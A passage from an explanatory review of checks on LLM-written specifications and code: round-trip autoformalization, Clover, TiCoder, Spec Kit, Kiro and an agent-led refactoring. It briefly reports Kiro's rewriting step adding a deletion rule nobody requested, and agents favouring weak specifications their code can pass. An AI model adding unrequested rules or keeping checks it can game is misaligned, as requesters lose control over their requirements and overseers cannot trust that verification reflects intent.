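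The sample must also resemble the work that the agent will do. A team that tested only Python files with the models in DELEGATE-52 would have found almost no losses and learned nothing about its prose specifications. Random sampling can also miss rare but important edits, so it makes sense to test those separately, without counting them towards the bound. A clean result applies only to the model, prompts and tools that the team tested, so the team has to restart the count if the supplier replaces the model.

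How much a clean result shows depends on the comparison in step 4. If the project's tests detect only half of all violations, a clean run of n trials limits the rate of detected failures to 3/n and the true failure rate to twice that, so the 300 trials support a claim of "under 2%". Few teams know what share of violations their tests detect, but they can estimate it by inserting faults of the kind they fear and counting how many the tests catch.

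Trials on this scale are cheap for short programs. Tadesse and colleagues estimate that checking and correcting all 300 specifications cost about $13. But PROOF used almost ten million tokens to describe and rebuild a whole project, Seaborn, once, so 300 such round trips would take nearly three billion. A team with a large project will usually have to sample edits to single functions or modules instead, and the resulting bound will not cover faults that appear only when the parts are combined.

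## Experiments that start from the written requirement

A round trip can also start from the written requirement. A model turns the requirement into code or a formula, then describes the result in prose. Someone then compares that description with the original requirement. This tests the law get(create(a)) = a when the code is a first version, and PutGet when it updates existing code. Unlike a round trip from code, it can reveal that the translator dropped part of the requirement. The comparison is the hard part because no algorithm can reliably decide whether two passages mean the same thing.

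Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, avoid this problem by adding a third translation, which lets them compare two formulas instead of two texts.

### A round trip through Texas law

Their procedure uses a separate call to a language model for each translation, and no call has any memory of the others:

1. The model translates a rule, a, from prose into a logical formula, f₁.
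2. It describes f₁ in prose, which gives a′.
3. It translates a′ into a second formula, f₂.

The solver Z3, which BIRDS also uses, then looks for a case where one formula is true and the other is false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent.

In an invented example, a rule says that cyclists must use a front lamp at night. If the third step leaves out "at night", the solver can return the case of a cyclist riding without a lamp at noon, who obeys f₁ but breaks f₂.

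The solver can compare the formulas only if they use the same terms, so the researchers gave the models a fixed vocabulary for each area of law, with terms for things like vehicles, roads and speeds. They took 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code, on topics such as overtaking and signalling, and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, on topics such as hunting seasons and fishing licences. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each translated all the rules.

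Before any repair, the two formulas agreed for 44.7% to 67.1% of rules, depending on the model and the area of law. In an earlier version of the paper, Amrollahi and colleagues gave the upper figure as 66.2% because they counted a rule for which GPT-5.2 never produced a first formula.

When the formulas disagreed, the system gave a model both texts and both formulas to identify the first step that had lost meaning and explain the fault. Another model call repaired that step, and the system reran the later steps. It attempted this repair at most three times per rule. The researchers compared this method with repairing a randomly chosen step and with starting again from the original rule. The table gives the percentage of rules for which the formulas agreed.

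| Rules and translating model | No repair | Random step | Start again | Diagnosed step | Diagnosed step, with Claude diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | same |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% | same |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

Only good diagnoses helped. GPT-5.2 blamed the first step in 83% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules when the prompt told it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. Without that instruction, the figures were 9% and 16%. In a rerun of the experiments, Claude's advantage over starting again disappeared on the wildlife rules but remained large on the traffic rules.

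The first formulas may have improved less than the percentages did. A team would use f₁ and discard f₂, and only a repair to the first step changes f₁. Claude placed the fault in that step in 25% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 32% on wildlife rules. Most of its repairs therefore changed only the description or the second formula, which are used to check the first.

A small human check also suggests that many disagreements were false alarms. One of the researchers compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules, without knowing the solver's verdicts. Thirteen of the 14 formulas that had passed captured the rule fully, as did 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had one detail wrong. As expected, the formulas that passed were fully correct more often, but with so few formulas, chance alone would favor them by at least this much about one time in five.

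No repair method worked for 26 of the rules. These rules often contained nested conditions, exceptions, or thresholds that depend on something else, and some needed a term that the vocabulary lacked. The second step sometimes described an exception as an ordinary rule, and the third step then encoded the opposite of the original. Software requirements contain the same structures, such as a rate limit that depends on the type of customer.

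### Two formulas that agree and are both wrong

The solver's check is weaker than the lens law. If get(create(a)) = a, then applying create to both sides gives

create(get(create(a))) = create(a),

which is the equation f₂ = f₁ that the solver tests. The reverse does not follow, because create may turn two different rules into the same formula.

Suppose the first step drops "at night", so that f₁ requires a lamp at all times. The second step accurately describes f₁ as "cyclists must use a front lamp", and the third step turns this into the same formula. The solver finds the formulas equivalent, although both are wrong. Comparing a′ with a would reveal the missing words.

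For this reason, Amrollahi and colleagues also compared the two texts, using a small language model trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another. They counted a rule as having drifted if the model classified the texts as unrelated or contradictory. After repair, drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among rules that failed the solver's check as among those that passed. The gap also existed before repair, when 24.1% of failing rules and 15.1% of passing ones had drifted, so it did not arise merely because the repairs left the hardest rules unsolved.

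Agreement between formulas is therefore some evidence that the first formula is faithful, but repair increased agreement much more than it reduced drift. In the study's combined counts, the share of rules with equivalent formulas rose from 57% to 83%, while the share of all rules with drift fell only from 19.0% to 17.7%.

The drift measure is rough. Overlapping words tend to mislead the small model, and it often labeled a faithful description as stricter than the original because it was longer. The measure would also usually miss the dropped "at night". A rule that requires a lamp at all times implies one that requires it at night, so the two texts are neither unrelated nor contradictory.

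Both comparisons can miss the same error. For example, "at most 100 requests per minute" could mean a limit for each user or for all users together. If the model formalizes the wrong reading and then describes it in those same words, the texts match exactly and the formulas may match too.

### Code as a third description

Comparing a program, its documentation and its formal specification gives more chances to find a disagreement than comparing two formulas. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presents an early system for checking all three. It runs six checks, one in each direction between each pair. In one, Dafny verifies that the code meets the formal specification. In the other five, GPT-4 reconstructs one of the three from another, and the system compares the result with the original. It compares programs by running them on five inputs, formal specifications by having Dafny try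 to prove them equivalent, and documentation by asking GPT-4.

One Clover example is a function that returns the largest number in an array. Its formal specification has two main conditions, that no element exceeds the result and that some element equals it. If someone deletes the second condition, the code still passes verification, but the specification also allows 1,000 as the largest element of [3, 7]. A model that writes a new specification from the documentation should include both conditions. Dafny then cannot prove the two specifications equivalent, and Clover rejects the program.

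The researchers wrote 60 programs of textbook difficulty and four faulty versions of each, all of which passed Dafny's ordinary verification. Clover rejected all 240 faulty versions. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when each check had one attempt, and 52, or 87%, when each had ten. It also rejected nine of 33 programs from another collection, and six of those nine contained mistakes.

In these programs, the code, the documentation and the formal specification each determined a single output for every input. Reconstruction requires this, just as rebuilding code from a description requires an invertible get function, because if the documentation allows several outputs, a correct reconstruction can differ from the original. Few specifications of ordinary business software would meet this requirement.

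The prose comparison was the weakest part of the system. When the two texts did not contradict each other, GPT-4 often missed information that only one of them contained, which is the kind of omission PutGet is supposed to catch. The check that reconstructs formal conditions from the documentation, and so ends in a proof, did much better, rejecting every version in which the researchers had weakened only the formal specification. This supports Amrollahi and colleagues' decision to compare formulas, provided someone also checks for omissions that both formulas share.

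The tests left out programs in which all three descriptions had changed. Sun and colleagues point out that if the changes are consistent, the result is a correct program for some other task. The requester would still have the wrong program, and Clover could not detect the mistake. This can easily happen when one model misreads a request and then writes the code, the documentation and the specification. The 87% is out of date because GPT-4 is far behind current models, but a better model would not fix this problem.

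### Two independent readings of the same text

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) examines how often two models agree when each formalizes the same text separately. The texts were 96 descriptions of who may join a clinical trial, with requirements such as a minimum age. One model wrote a formal condition. The other was given the names of the variables in that condition, but not the thresholds, and wrote a small program that decides whether a patient is eligible. Dafny then checked whether the condition and the program gave the same answer for every possible patient.

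In a first version, both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 documents passed at the first attempt. Maji concludes that this pass rate does not measure the quality of the formalizations, because the models never had a chance to disagree. When each model read the original text itself, agreement fell sharply.

| Model writing the condition | Model writing the program | Agreed | Contradictory thresholds | One model missed conditions |
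|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4 mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% |

With GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, the two readings matched for 78.6% of documents with up to three conditions, 52.8% of those with four to seven and 15.4% of those with eight or more. Each additional condition is another place where the readings can differ, so a team should compare a long specification one requirement at a time.

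Some of the disagreement comes from the instructions, because Maji told the first model to read literally and the second to infer thresholds that the text only implied. The experiment also has no correct answers to compare with, so a low rate of agreement may mean that one model was right and the other wrong. The results still help to interpret the Texas study. If a model can disagree with itself about a single text, some of that study's mismatched formulas probably came from ordinary variation between calls, even where the intermediate description was accurate.

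Agreement between the models was also sometimes meaningless. In one case, the second model found no thresholds in the text and wrote a program that called the first model's condition. Dafny accepted this because the two then gave the same answer by definition. Maji caught it with a separate search for the condition's name. In another case, two models agreed on a condition that no patient could meet.

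### How shared errors weaken agreement

Suppose two translators each misread 20% of requirements. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of requirements and both are wrong on 4%. Even if they always make the same mistake when both are wrong, they agree on 68% of requirements, and 4/68 of those, or about 6%, are wrong, compared with 20% for a single translator.

If the translators misread the same 20% in the same way, they agree on everything, so comparing their readings catches no errors and 20% of the agreed readings are wrong. If only half of each translator's errors are shared in this way, between 12% and 14% of the agreed readings are wrong, and shared errors account for nearly all of those mistakes.

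Translators can share errors because they have similar tendencies or because one depends on the other's output. Two calls to one model have similar tendencies, and different models also often fail on the same tasks, as Mehta found for bug fixes. In the Texas study, the third step receives only a description of the first formula, so it cannot recover a condition that the first step dropped. In Maji's design, both models read the original text, so a condition that only one of them drops shows up as a disagreement. Two separate readings of the original are therefore better than a chain for finding dropped requirements, although they produce more false alarms.

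A fixed vocabulary can also lead both translators to omit the same condition. Maji's models skipped every condition without a number, such as informed consent, so two formalizations could agree perfectly even though both left out those conditions.

### Measuring a specification with tests

Tests can supply information that the written requirement lacks, because the person who chooses the expected output may have a particular reading in mind. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, uses tests to measure the quality of a formal specification. Let T be a set of tests, each with an input i and a correct output o:

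- The specification is sound for T if it accepts every pair (i, o) in T.
- Its completeness for T is the share of altered pairs (i, o′), each with a wrong output in place of o, that it rejects.

A specification that accepts everything is sound but has a completeness of zero, so, like the constant lens, it passes a check without protecting anything. A team can measure soundness and completeness before any code exists. Many formal specifications contain conditions on all possible values, which a computer cannot simply run, so Lahiri uses Dafny to try to prove that the specification holds for each particular input and output.

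One task was to find the elements that two arrays have in common. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the expected result is [4, 5]. GPT-4 wrote a specification with two conditions:

- if x is in the result, then x is in both arrays;
- the result contains no repeats.

The correct result meets both conditions, so the specification is sound for this test. The wrong result [6] breaks the first condition because 6 is not in the second array. But [4] alone and [5] alone each meet both conditions. Lahiri notes in the later article that the empty list does too, since it has no elements that could violate either one. A function that always returned an empty list would therefore pass verification. The specification's completeness score was 0.6.

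The first condition is faulty because it works in only one direction. It allows only shared elements in the result but does not require all of them. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" corrects this. Since 4 and 5 are in both arrays, the result must then contain both, so the specification rejects [4], [5] and the empty list.

Human reviewers had given the faulty version their highest rating. At least two others of the 64 specifications that Lahiri could check had the same rating but were too weak. One, for the largest difference between any two elements of a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference. But most of the reviewers' ratings matched the scores.

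Some specifications failed the soundness check because the tests were wrong. For example, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. A conflict between a test and a specification shows that one of them is wrong, but not which one.

The tests also caught a specification that GPT-4 had based on the unintended meaning of "remove duplicates". A round trip from that phrase could easily have missed the error, because the phrase fits both meanings while the expected output fits only one.

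A completeness score depends on which wrong outputs the test contains. Lahiri generated them with simple changes, such as adding a random number or dropping an element. The later article notes that wrong outputs should resemble the mistakes that people and models make. Real mistakes may be harder to catch. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects, postconditions written by language models caught about one bug in eight. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) also measures completeness with deliberate changes, and reports that the measure agrees with human judgement. The annotators considered only 8 of 20 model-written specifications complete.

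### Well-formed specifications with the wrong meaning

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had language models translate thousands of formal specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean. Another model compared each translation with its original to catch faults such as a postcondition replaced by one that is always true. The researchers then tested whether models could write verified code for the translated specifications.

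They also inspected five randomly chosen successes by hand for each language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. Some of the weak ones were already incomplete in the human-written original. The verifier correctly accepted the code in all these cases because the code met the specification it was checked against.

These percentages probably overstate how common such faults are in the whole collection, because the researchers looked only at tasks that a model had solved, and specifications that are too weak are easier to satisfy. But a team that keeps only verified code introduces the same bias. If an agent writes several candidate specifications and keeps the first one it can prove its code against, it will tend to keep a weak one.

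Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) find a similar gap in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies. Language models usually produce formal text with valid syntax, but its meaning is often wrong. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from prose into PDDL, a language for describing planning tasks, had the right meaning. These results may not apply to software specifications or newer models. The survey rates the certainty of the evidence for seven of its nine main claims at the lowest possible level, because each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow fields.

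### Whether the format of a text changes the program

A team might get more consistent readings by writing its requirements in a fixed format. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM...*, tested this in a randomized experiment, with the analysis set in advance. The texts were five short accounts based on psychological theories. One format wrote each statement as an ordinary conditional sentence. The other put the same words on three labelled lines: what to hold fixed, what to change, and which way the result should move.

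GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 turned each text into a program of 11 equations, using 320 requests in total. A fixed program then varied the inputs and measured how similarly the two models' programs responded. The scoring used no language model.

The labelled format did not make the programs reliably more alike. Panossian had set 27 criteria for success, and no analysis met more than six. One score measured whether two programs from the same text resembled each other more than programs from different texts did. It came out between 0.469 and 0.523, where 0.5 is chance and the target was 0.80. The one partial exception came when two inputs changed together. The labelled format then brought the two models' programs closer, but on one of the two scales the effect was too small to meet the target.

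The criteria were demanding, so the result does not rule out a small benefit, and both models are behind current ones. But the near-chance scores fit the theory's prediction for a text that many programs satisfy. The accounts did not specify which variables to use or how much weight to give each, and rearranging the same words could not add that information. A template for software specifications might help more if it also included prompts for missing facts, such as whether a limit applies to each user. The experiment did not test this because Panossian kept the content identical in both formats.

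## Studies of developers and of specification tools in use

When a written requirement leaves something out, someone has to go back to the requester. TiCoder, the tool that asks users about sample tests, does this systematically. The method dates from *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022). Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, later tried it with programmers. It works in a loop:

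1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests from the request.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.
4. The user accepts the test, rejects it, or answers that the input should never occur. If the user accepts or rejects it, TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer and moves on to the next test.

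An even split is best because about half the candidates drop out whichever way the user answers.

Lahiri illustrates the method with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." TiCoder first asks whether [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3], and the user says yes. It then asks whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2], and the user says no. The second answer rules out programs that keep repeated elements, which the first could not do because neither of its lists contains a repeat.

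Several programs could still fit both answers. One that ignores any number occurring twice in a list returns [2,3] for the first pair and an empty list for the second. In another version of TiCoder, the user supplies the right output when rejecting a test, and supplying [2] would eliminate this program as well. The order of the result would still be undetermined until TiCoder showed the user a test with a pair such as [3,2] and [2,3].

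### The study with 15 developers

Fakhoury and colleagues gave each participant three short Python tasks. Each task came with four faulty programs written by GPT-3.5 and one correct reference solution. Participants had to decide which program, if any, was correct. They used a different assistant for each task. One assistant only showed all five programs. Another first asked participants to accept or reject two tests, and a third asked them to write the expected output for two inputs. The last two assistants then removed the programs that conflicted with the participant's answers.

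| | No questions | Accept or reject tests | Write the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not. Participants reported significantly less mental load with either form of question.

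The study was small and tightly controlled. Of its 15 participants, six worked in industry and nine in academia, although Lahiri's later article describes them all as professional developers. Participants could not edit the request or the code, and the researchers had picked tests that would expose one or two of the faulty programs, whereas tests generated in ordinary use may expose none. Participants who answered the questions correctly had only three or four programs left to inspect, but that alone cannot explain the result, since a random choice among three is right only a third of the time.

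Participants judged the programs against a description the researchers had written, so the study measures how well people recognise code that fits a stated intent, not how well they can express their own.

People also gave wrong answers. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that output accepted it. Half of those who had to write the output themselves wrote 3. After a wrong answer like this, TiCoder discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question.

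To test more tasks, the researchers had the reference solution answer TiCoder's questions in place of a user. On 427 short Python problems, the top-ranked program from GPT-4-32k was correct for 67.1% of problems without questions, 81.6% after one question and 83.7% after five. Putting all of the benchmark's own tests into the prompt gave 80.9%, so one question helped about as much as the full set of tests. Real users would probably gain less, because they sometimes answer wrongly. The models are also several generations old. Newer ones should write fewer faulty candidates, but they still cannot determine from an ambiguous request which meaning the user intended. Li and colleagues' later experiment with Upwork commissions used a newer model and much larger tasks, but it also simulated the client.

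### How an answer narrows the choice of put

An agent can use the same kind of question to find out which of several lawful puts the requester wants. When the service's free limit rises from 100 to 200, the puts considered earlier give a paid limit of 900, 800 or 1,800. The agent could generate these candidate updates and show the requester the three results. If the requester picks 900, the agent can discard the puts that keep the total or the ratio constant.

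However, an answer settles only the case in the question. Suppose one agent always keeps the paid limit at 900, and another lowers it when necessary to keep the total of the two limits within 1,200. Both set the paid limit to 900 when the free limit is 200. If the free limit later rises to 400, the first agent leaves the paid limit at 900 and the second lowers it to 800. The requester can cover every case by stating the rule that the paid limit never depends on the free one, which amounts to naming a complement, but a rule is harder to judge than an example.

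TiCoder also finds an ambiguity only if the candidates disagree about it. If every candidate counts all users' requests together, TiCoder gives the lowest priority to a test in which two users each send 60 requests, and the requester may never see it. Lahiri adds that generating enough different candidates becomes expensive for large programs.

Once the user accepts a test, it can stay with the code. If a later agent reverses the choice, the test will fail, even when the agent never saw the original conversation.

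### What Spec Kit and Kiro record and check

TiCoder's questions cover single functions, whereas tools for spec-driven development cover whole features and store the requester's decisions in files. Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit, works with 30 coding agents, according to GitHub. For each feature it produces a specification, then a plan based on the specification, then a list of tasks based on the plan. It also keeps a "constitution" of principles for the whole project. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, keeps one file each for requirements, design and tasks.

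Both tools record links between these files. Requirements in Spec Kit have identifiers, as Plannotator's *GitHub Spec Kit* describes. The tasks shown in Context7's *Spec Kit* have labels such as US1, for the first user story, and often include the path of the file to change. In Kiro, a developer can hover over a test property to see which requirement and task it belongs to. These links help people find the relevant code, but code written for a correctly labelled task can still do the wrong thing. GitHub's *Community Extensions* lists add-ons that trace documentation automatically or keep it linked to reported issues.

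The table shows the main checks in the two tools and the condition from lens theory that each one comes closest to.

| Check | What it examines | Nearest condition | Formal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spec Kit's `analyze` | Specification, plan and tasks, before coding | Consistency between the three files | No |
| Spec Kit's `converge` | Code against the three files | PutGet, for dropped requirements | No |
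| Kiro's requirements analysis | Requirements against one another | None, but it can show that no code could meet them all | Yes |
| Kiro's property-based tests | Code against properties taken from the requirements | PutGet, on random inputs | Precise tests, but no proof |
| Kiro's tests for unchanged behaviour | Listed behaviour before and after a bug fix | A constant complement | Precise tests, but no proof |

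GitHub added `converge` in June 2026, after the contributor BenBtg (2026) proposed it. The command checks the code against the specification, plan and tasks, which it treats as the only source of intent, and adds tasks for any missing work. In *Spec Kit*, GitHub tells users to repeat the task and coding steps until the command reports "Converged". Akka, which makes a similar set of commands, has its own version and suggests running it after manual edits.

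A search for missing work can reveal that the list function doesn't keep the original order. It is less suited to finding the filter that skips non-integers, because that filter is an unrequested addition. Lahiri raises the more basic objection that Spec Kit's specifications are informal prose, so a verifier can't check code against them.

Kiro's property-based tests are more precise. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* says the tool derives properties from the requirements, for example that any car a user adds to favourites appears in that user's list. When a random input breaks a property, the tool reduces it to the smallest input that still breaks the property, and the developer decides whether to correct the code, the test or the requirement. The tests are optional by default and available only in Kiro's desktop editor. Kiro warns that they are not formal verification and that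 a property that is too weak will pass even when the behaviour is wrong.

For bug fixes, Kiro's *Best practices* advises developers to list the behaviour that must stay the same, in sentences containing "SHALL CONTINUE TO". According to Kiro's *New spec types*, the tool then generates tests to show that the bug exists, that the fix removes it, and that the listed behaviour still works. If a developer fixed a bug in how the service counts free users' requests, one such sentence could protect the paid limit of 900. In practice, a user would name a complement this way, but the list protects only the behaviour that someone thought to include. GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* recommends giving similar instructions in ordinary prose, such as telling the agent not to change an existing response format.

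None of the five checks corresponds to GetPut or PutPut, but a team could test GetPut by rerunning the coding step on a feature that has already converged.

### Kiro's formal check of requirements

Amazon released the requirements analysis in May 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Like TiCoder, it turns disagreements between a model's answers into questions for the user, but it compares formulas instead of programs. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes the procedure:

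1. A model rewrites vague requirements in a form that someone could test.
2. A model translates each requirement into logic several times.
3. A solver puts equivalent translations into the same group.
4. If nearly all the translations are in one group, Kiro adopts that reading. If they are scattered over many groups, it uses none of them. If a few groups dominate, the solver works out when the two largest give different results, and Kiro asks the user which is right.

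A requirement to "remove the record" can mean deleting the record or hiding it while keeping it for audits. Kiro prompts the user to choose the intended meaning, then changes the requirement to match.

The solver also checks the requirements against each other. In an example about online orders, one rule requires the system to fulfil any order for goods in stock, and another forbids it to fulfil an order that the customer has cancelled and the shop has refunded. If a customer resubmits a cancelled order while the goods are in stock, the system cannot follow both rules, so the user has to change one. The solver can also find situations that no rule covers. Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* says that users can choose a suggested correction, write their own, or dismiss the question if the ambiguity is deliberate.

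This is stronger than asking a model whether a specification looks clear, because the solver compares two formulas exactly. But a model still writes the formulas, and if it misreads the text the same way every time, all the translations fall into one group and Kiro adopts that reading without asking. Maji's models often disagreed about the same text, so repeated translation should catch many ambiguities.

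The solver also needs background facts that nobody wrote down, such as that a customer cannot cancel an order before submitting it. Without them, it reports conflicts in situations that can never occur. Kiro has a model propose such facts several times and keeps those that recur often enough. Kiro names better models of this background knowledge as the main area for improvement, and gives no error rates for the analysis as a whole.

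The first step can also add requirements. In one of Kiro's examples, a property owner wants to delete a listing, and the tool adds a rule that rejects the deletion if the property has active leases. The rule is sensible for many businesses, but nobody asked for it, and a requester who doesn't read the revised file may not notice it. Users can also let a model answer the questions for them, which makes the file more precise without the requester having chosen any of the meanings.

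Finally, the analysis takes place before an agent writes the code from the revised prose, so a clean analysis does not show that the code is correct. Djinnlang also uses a verifier to check the code, but its users have to write formal specifications themselves.

### When the code or the specification changes alone

Under Kiro's documented procedure, a developer who edits the requirements asks for an updated design and then presses Sync Files, which adds tasks for the new requirements. The button also marks a task as complete if someone has already written the code for it. It does not change the requirements, so a developer who lowers a limit in the code has to correct the requirements separately.

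Spec Kit leaves the policy to each team. GitHub describes three options:

- Keep the files for each finished feature as a historical record.
- Maintain the specification and regenerate the plan and tasks from it.
- Let discoveries in the code, tasks or plan change the specification too, and then make all the files agree.

Spec Kit's *Spec Persistence Models* says that none of these is the default.

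With the first option, the specification describes one change, like the edits that an edit lens translates, rather than providing a view of the current code. In *spec driven*, the documentation of a similar tool, Spec Kitty, argues for this approach: a specification cannot drift if it is not meant to describe the present system, and agents can read the code to find out what the system does now. The drawback is that anyone checking whether the service still meets all its requirements must reconstruct them from past changes, some of which later changes have replaced.

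The second option resembles a lens whose put function updates existing code to match a revised specification. Spec Kit's ordinary commands can regenerate the task list, but some of the new tasks may describe work already done. An add-on described in *cc sdd* compares the revised tasks with the code and marks each one as done, in need of rework, or new. The agent then changes only what the revision requires, which helps protect details in the code that the specification omits.

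Under the third option, information must flow in both directions. The GitHub user MDean-Slalom asked for a command to do this. In the user's example, an agent has built the screens for a feature but users cannot reach them, and nobody has updated the acceptance criteria to match what the team released. The proposed command would question the developer and then revise the specification, plan and tasks. Spec Kit Community's *Spec-Kit Reconcile* is an add-on that does much of this, starting from a developer's description of the gap. `converge` instead adds tasks to make the code match the specification. If a developer deliberately lowered the free limit to 80 during an emergency, `converge` could therefore create a task to raise it again. Someone has to decide whether the specification or the code is right before running either command.

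These requests and commands show that users and toolmakers regard drift as a real problem, but not how common it is. MDean-Slalom's account is one user's illustration. A team could measure drift in its own projects by running `converge` on features it finished months ago and having a developer review the tasks the command adds. PROOF's comparison of fresh and maintained specifications would give a second estimate.

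Drift can also begin without an edit to either file. Kiro cites a study by Yang and colleagues (2025), which found that prompts with missing requirements were about twice as likely to give worse results when the model or prompt changed. A team that regenerates its code with a newer model may therefore lose behaviour that the old model happened to supply.

### A refactoring of 189 files

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a large change in which Abenhaïm had frozen the specification, so it could not drift during coding. The program was a 717,725-line extension for the code editor VS Code. Closing the panel that displayed an AI model's answer used to stop the model. Abenhaïm wanted the model to keep running, so that a user could reopen the panel and see the live answer with no text lost or repeated. Much of the program relied on the panel staying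 open.

An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol did the work in four stages:

1. It wrote a specification from Abenhaïm's request, and Abenhaïm skimmed it.
2. In 14 sessions it compared the specification with the existing code and made about 85 corrections. The number of files in the plan grew from 110 to 160. The last session found nothing to correct, so Abenhaïm froze the specification.
3. It wrote the code in about two hours and 20 minutes, and then fixed compilation and test errors.
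4. In 17 further sessions it compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped when two sessions in a row had found nothing.

Abenhaïm did not run the program until then. The new feature worked, the existing tests showed no regressions, and no bug appeared in about 30 later sessions of use. The change affected 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430, and nobody reviewed the code.

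In the fourth stage, a model repeatedly checked PutGet by judging whether the code matched the specification. Each session started with no memory of how the code was written. Because the specification was frozen, the agent could not resolve a mismatch by rewriting the requirement to suit the code. This fixed the direction of repair, as Stevens's orientation model does.

The number of corrections did not fall steadily. The fifth session made 2 and the eighth made 13. Three later sessions made 4 each, the next made 10, and the last two made none. Those two clean sessions are therefore modest evidence that no defects remained. If each session had a 50% chance of finding a particular defect, two independent sessions would both miss it 25% of the time. The real sessions were less independent because the same model ran them all. The totals come from the model's own reports, and about 25 of the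 85 corrections to the specification are estimates for sessions whose lists Abenhaïm could not recover.

All 17 checks compared the code with a 55-page specification that the requester had only skimmed. If the agent had misunderstood the request at the start, more of these checks would not have helped. Using the finished program did test it against the requester's intent, and after the release Abenhaïm changed one interface decision.

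The case shows that an agent can complete a change of this size without human code review, but not how often the method works. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. If the 30 later sessions were independent and typical of normal use, they would rule out a failure rate above about 10% per session, though rarer faults could still occur.

Abenhaïm also did not compare the procedure with another method, so it is unclear whether the agent needed 31 rounds of checking or would have done as well with five. Abenhaïm's company makes the agent, and Abenhaïm wrote the program, chose the task and judged the result. Abenhaïm acknowledges most of these limits and has published over 1,500 pages of logs. Anyone can download the versions from before and after the change and try the new feature, but the source code is private, so nobody else can repeat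 the refactoring. Abenhaïm proposes that an independent developer try the same procedure on a public codebase.
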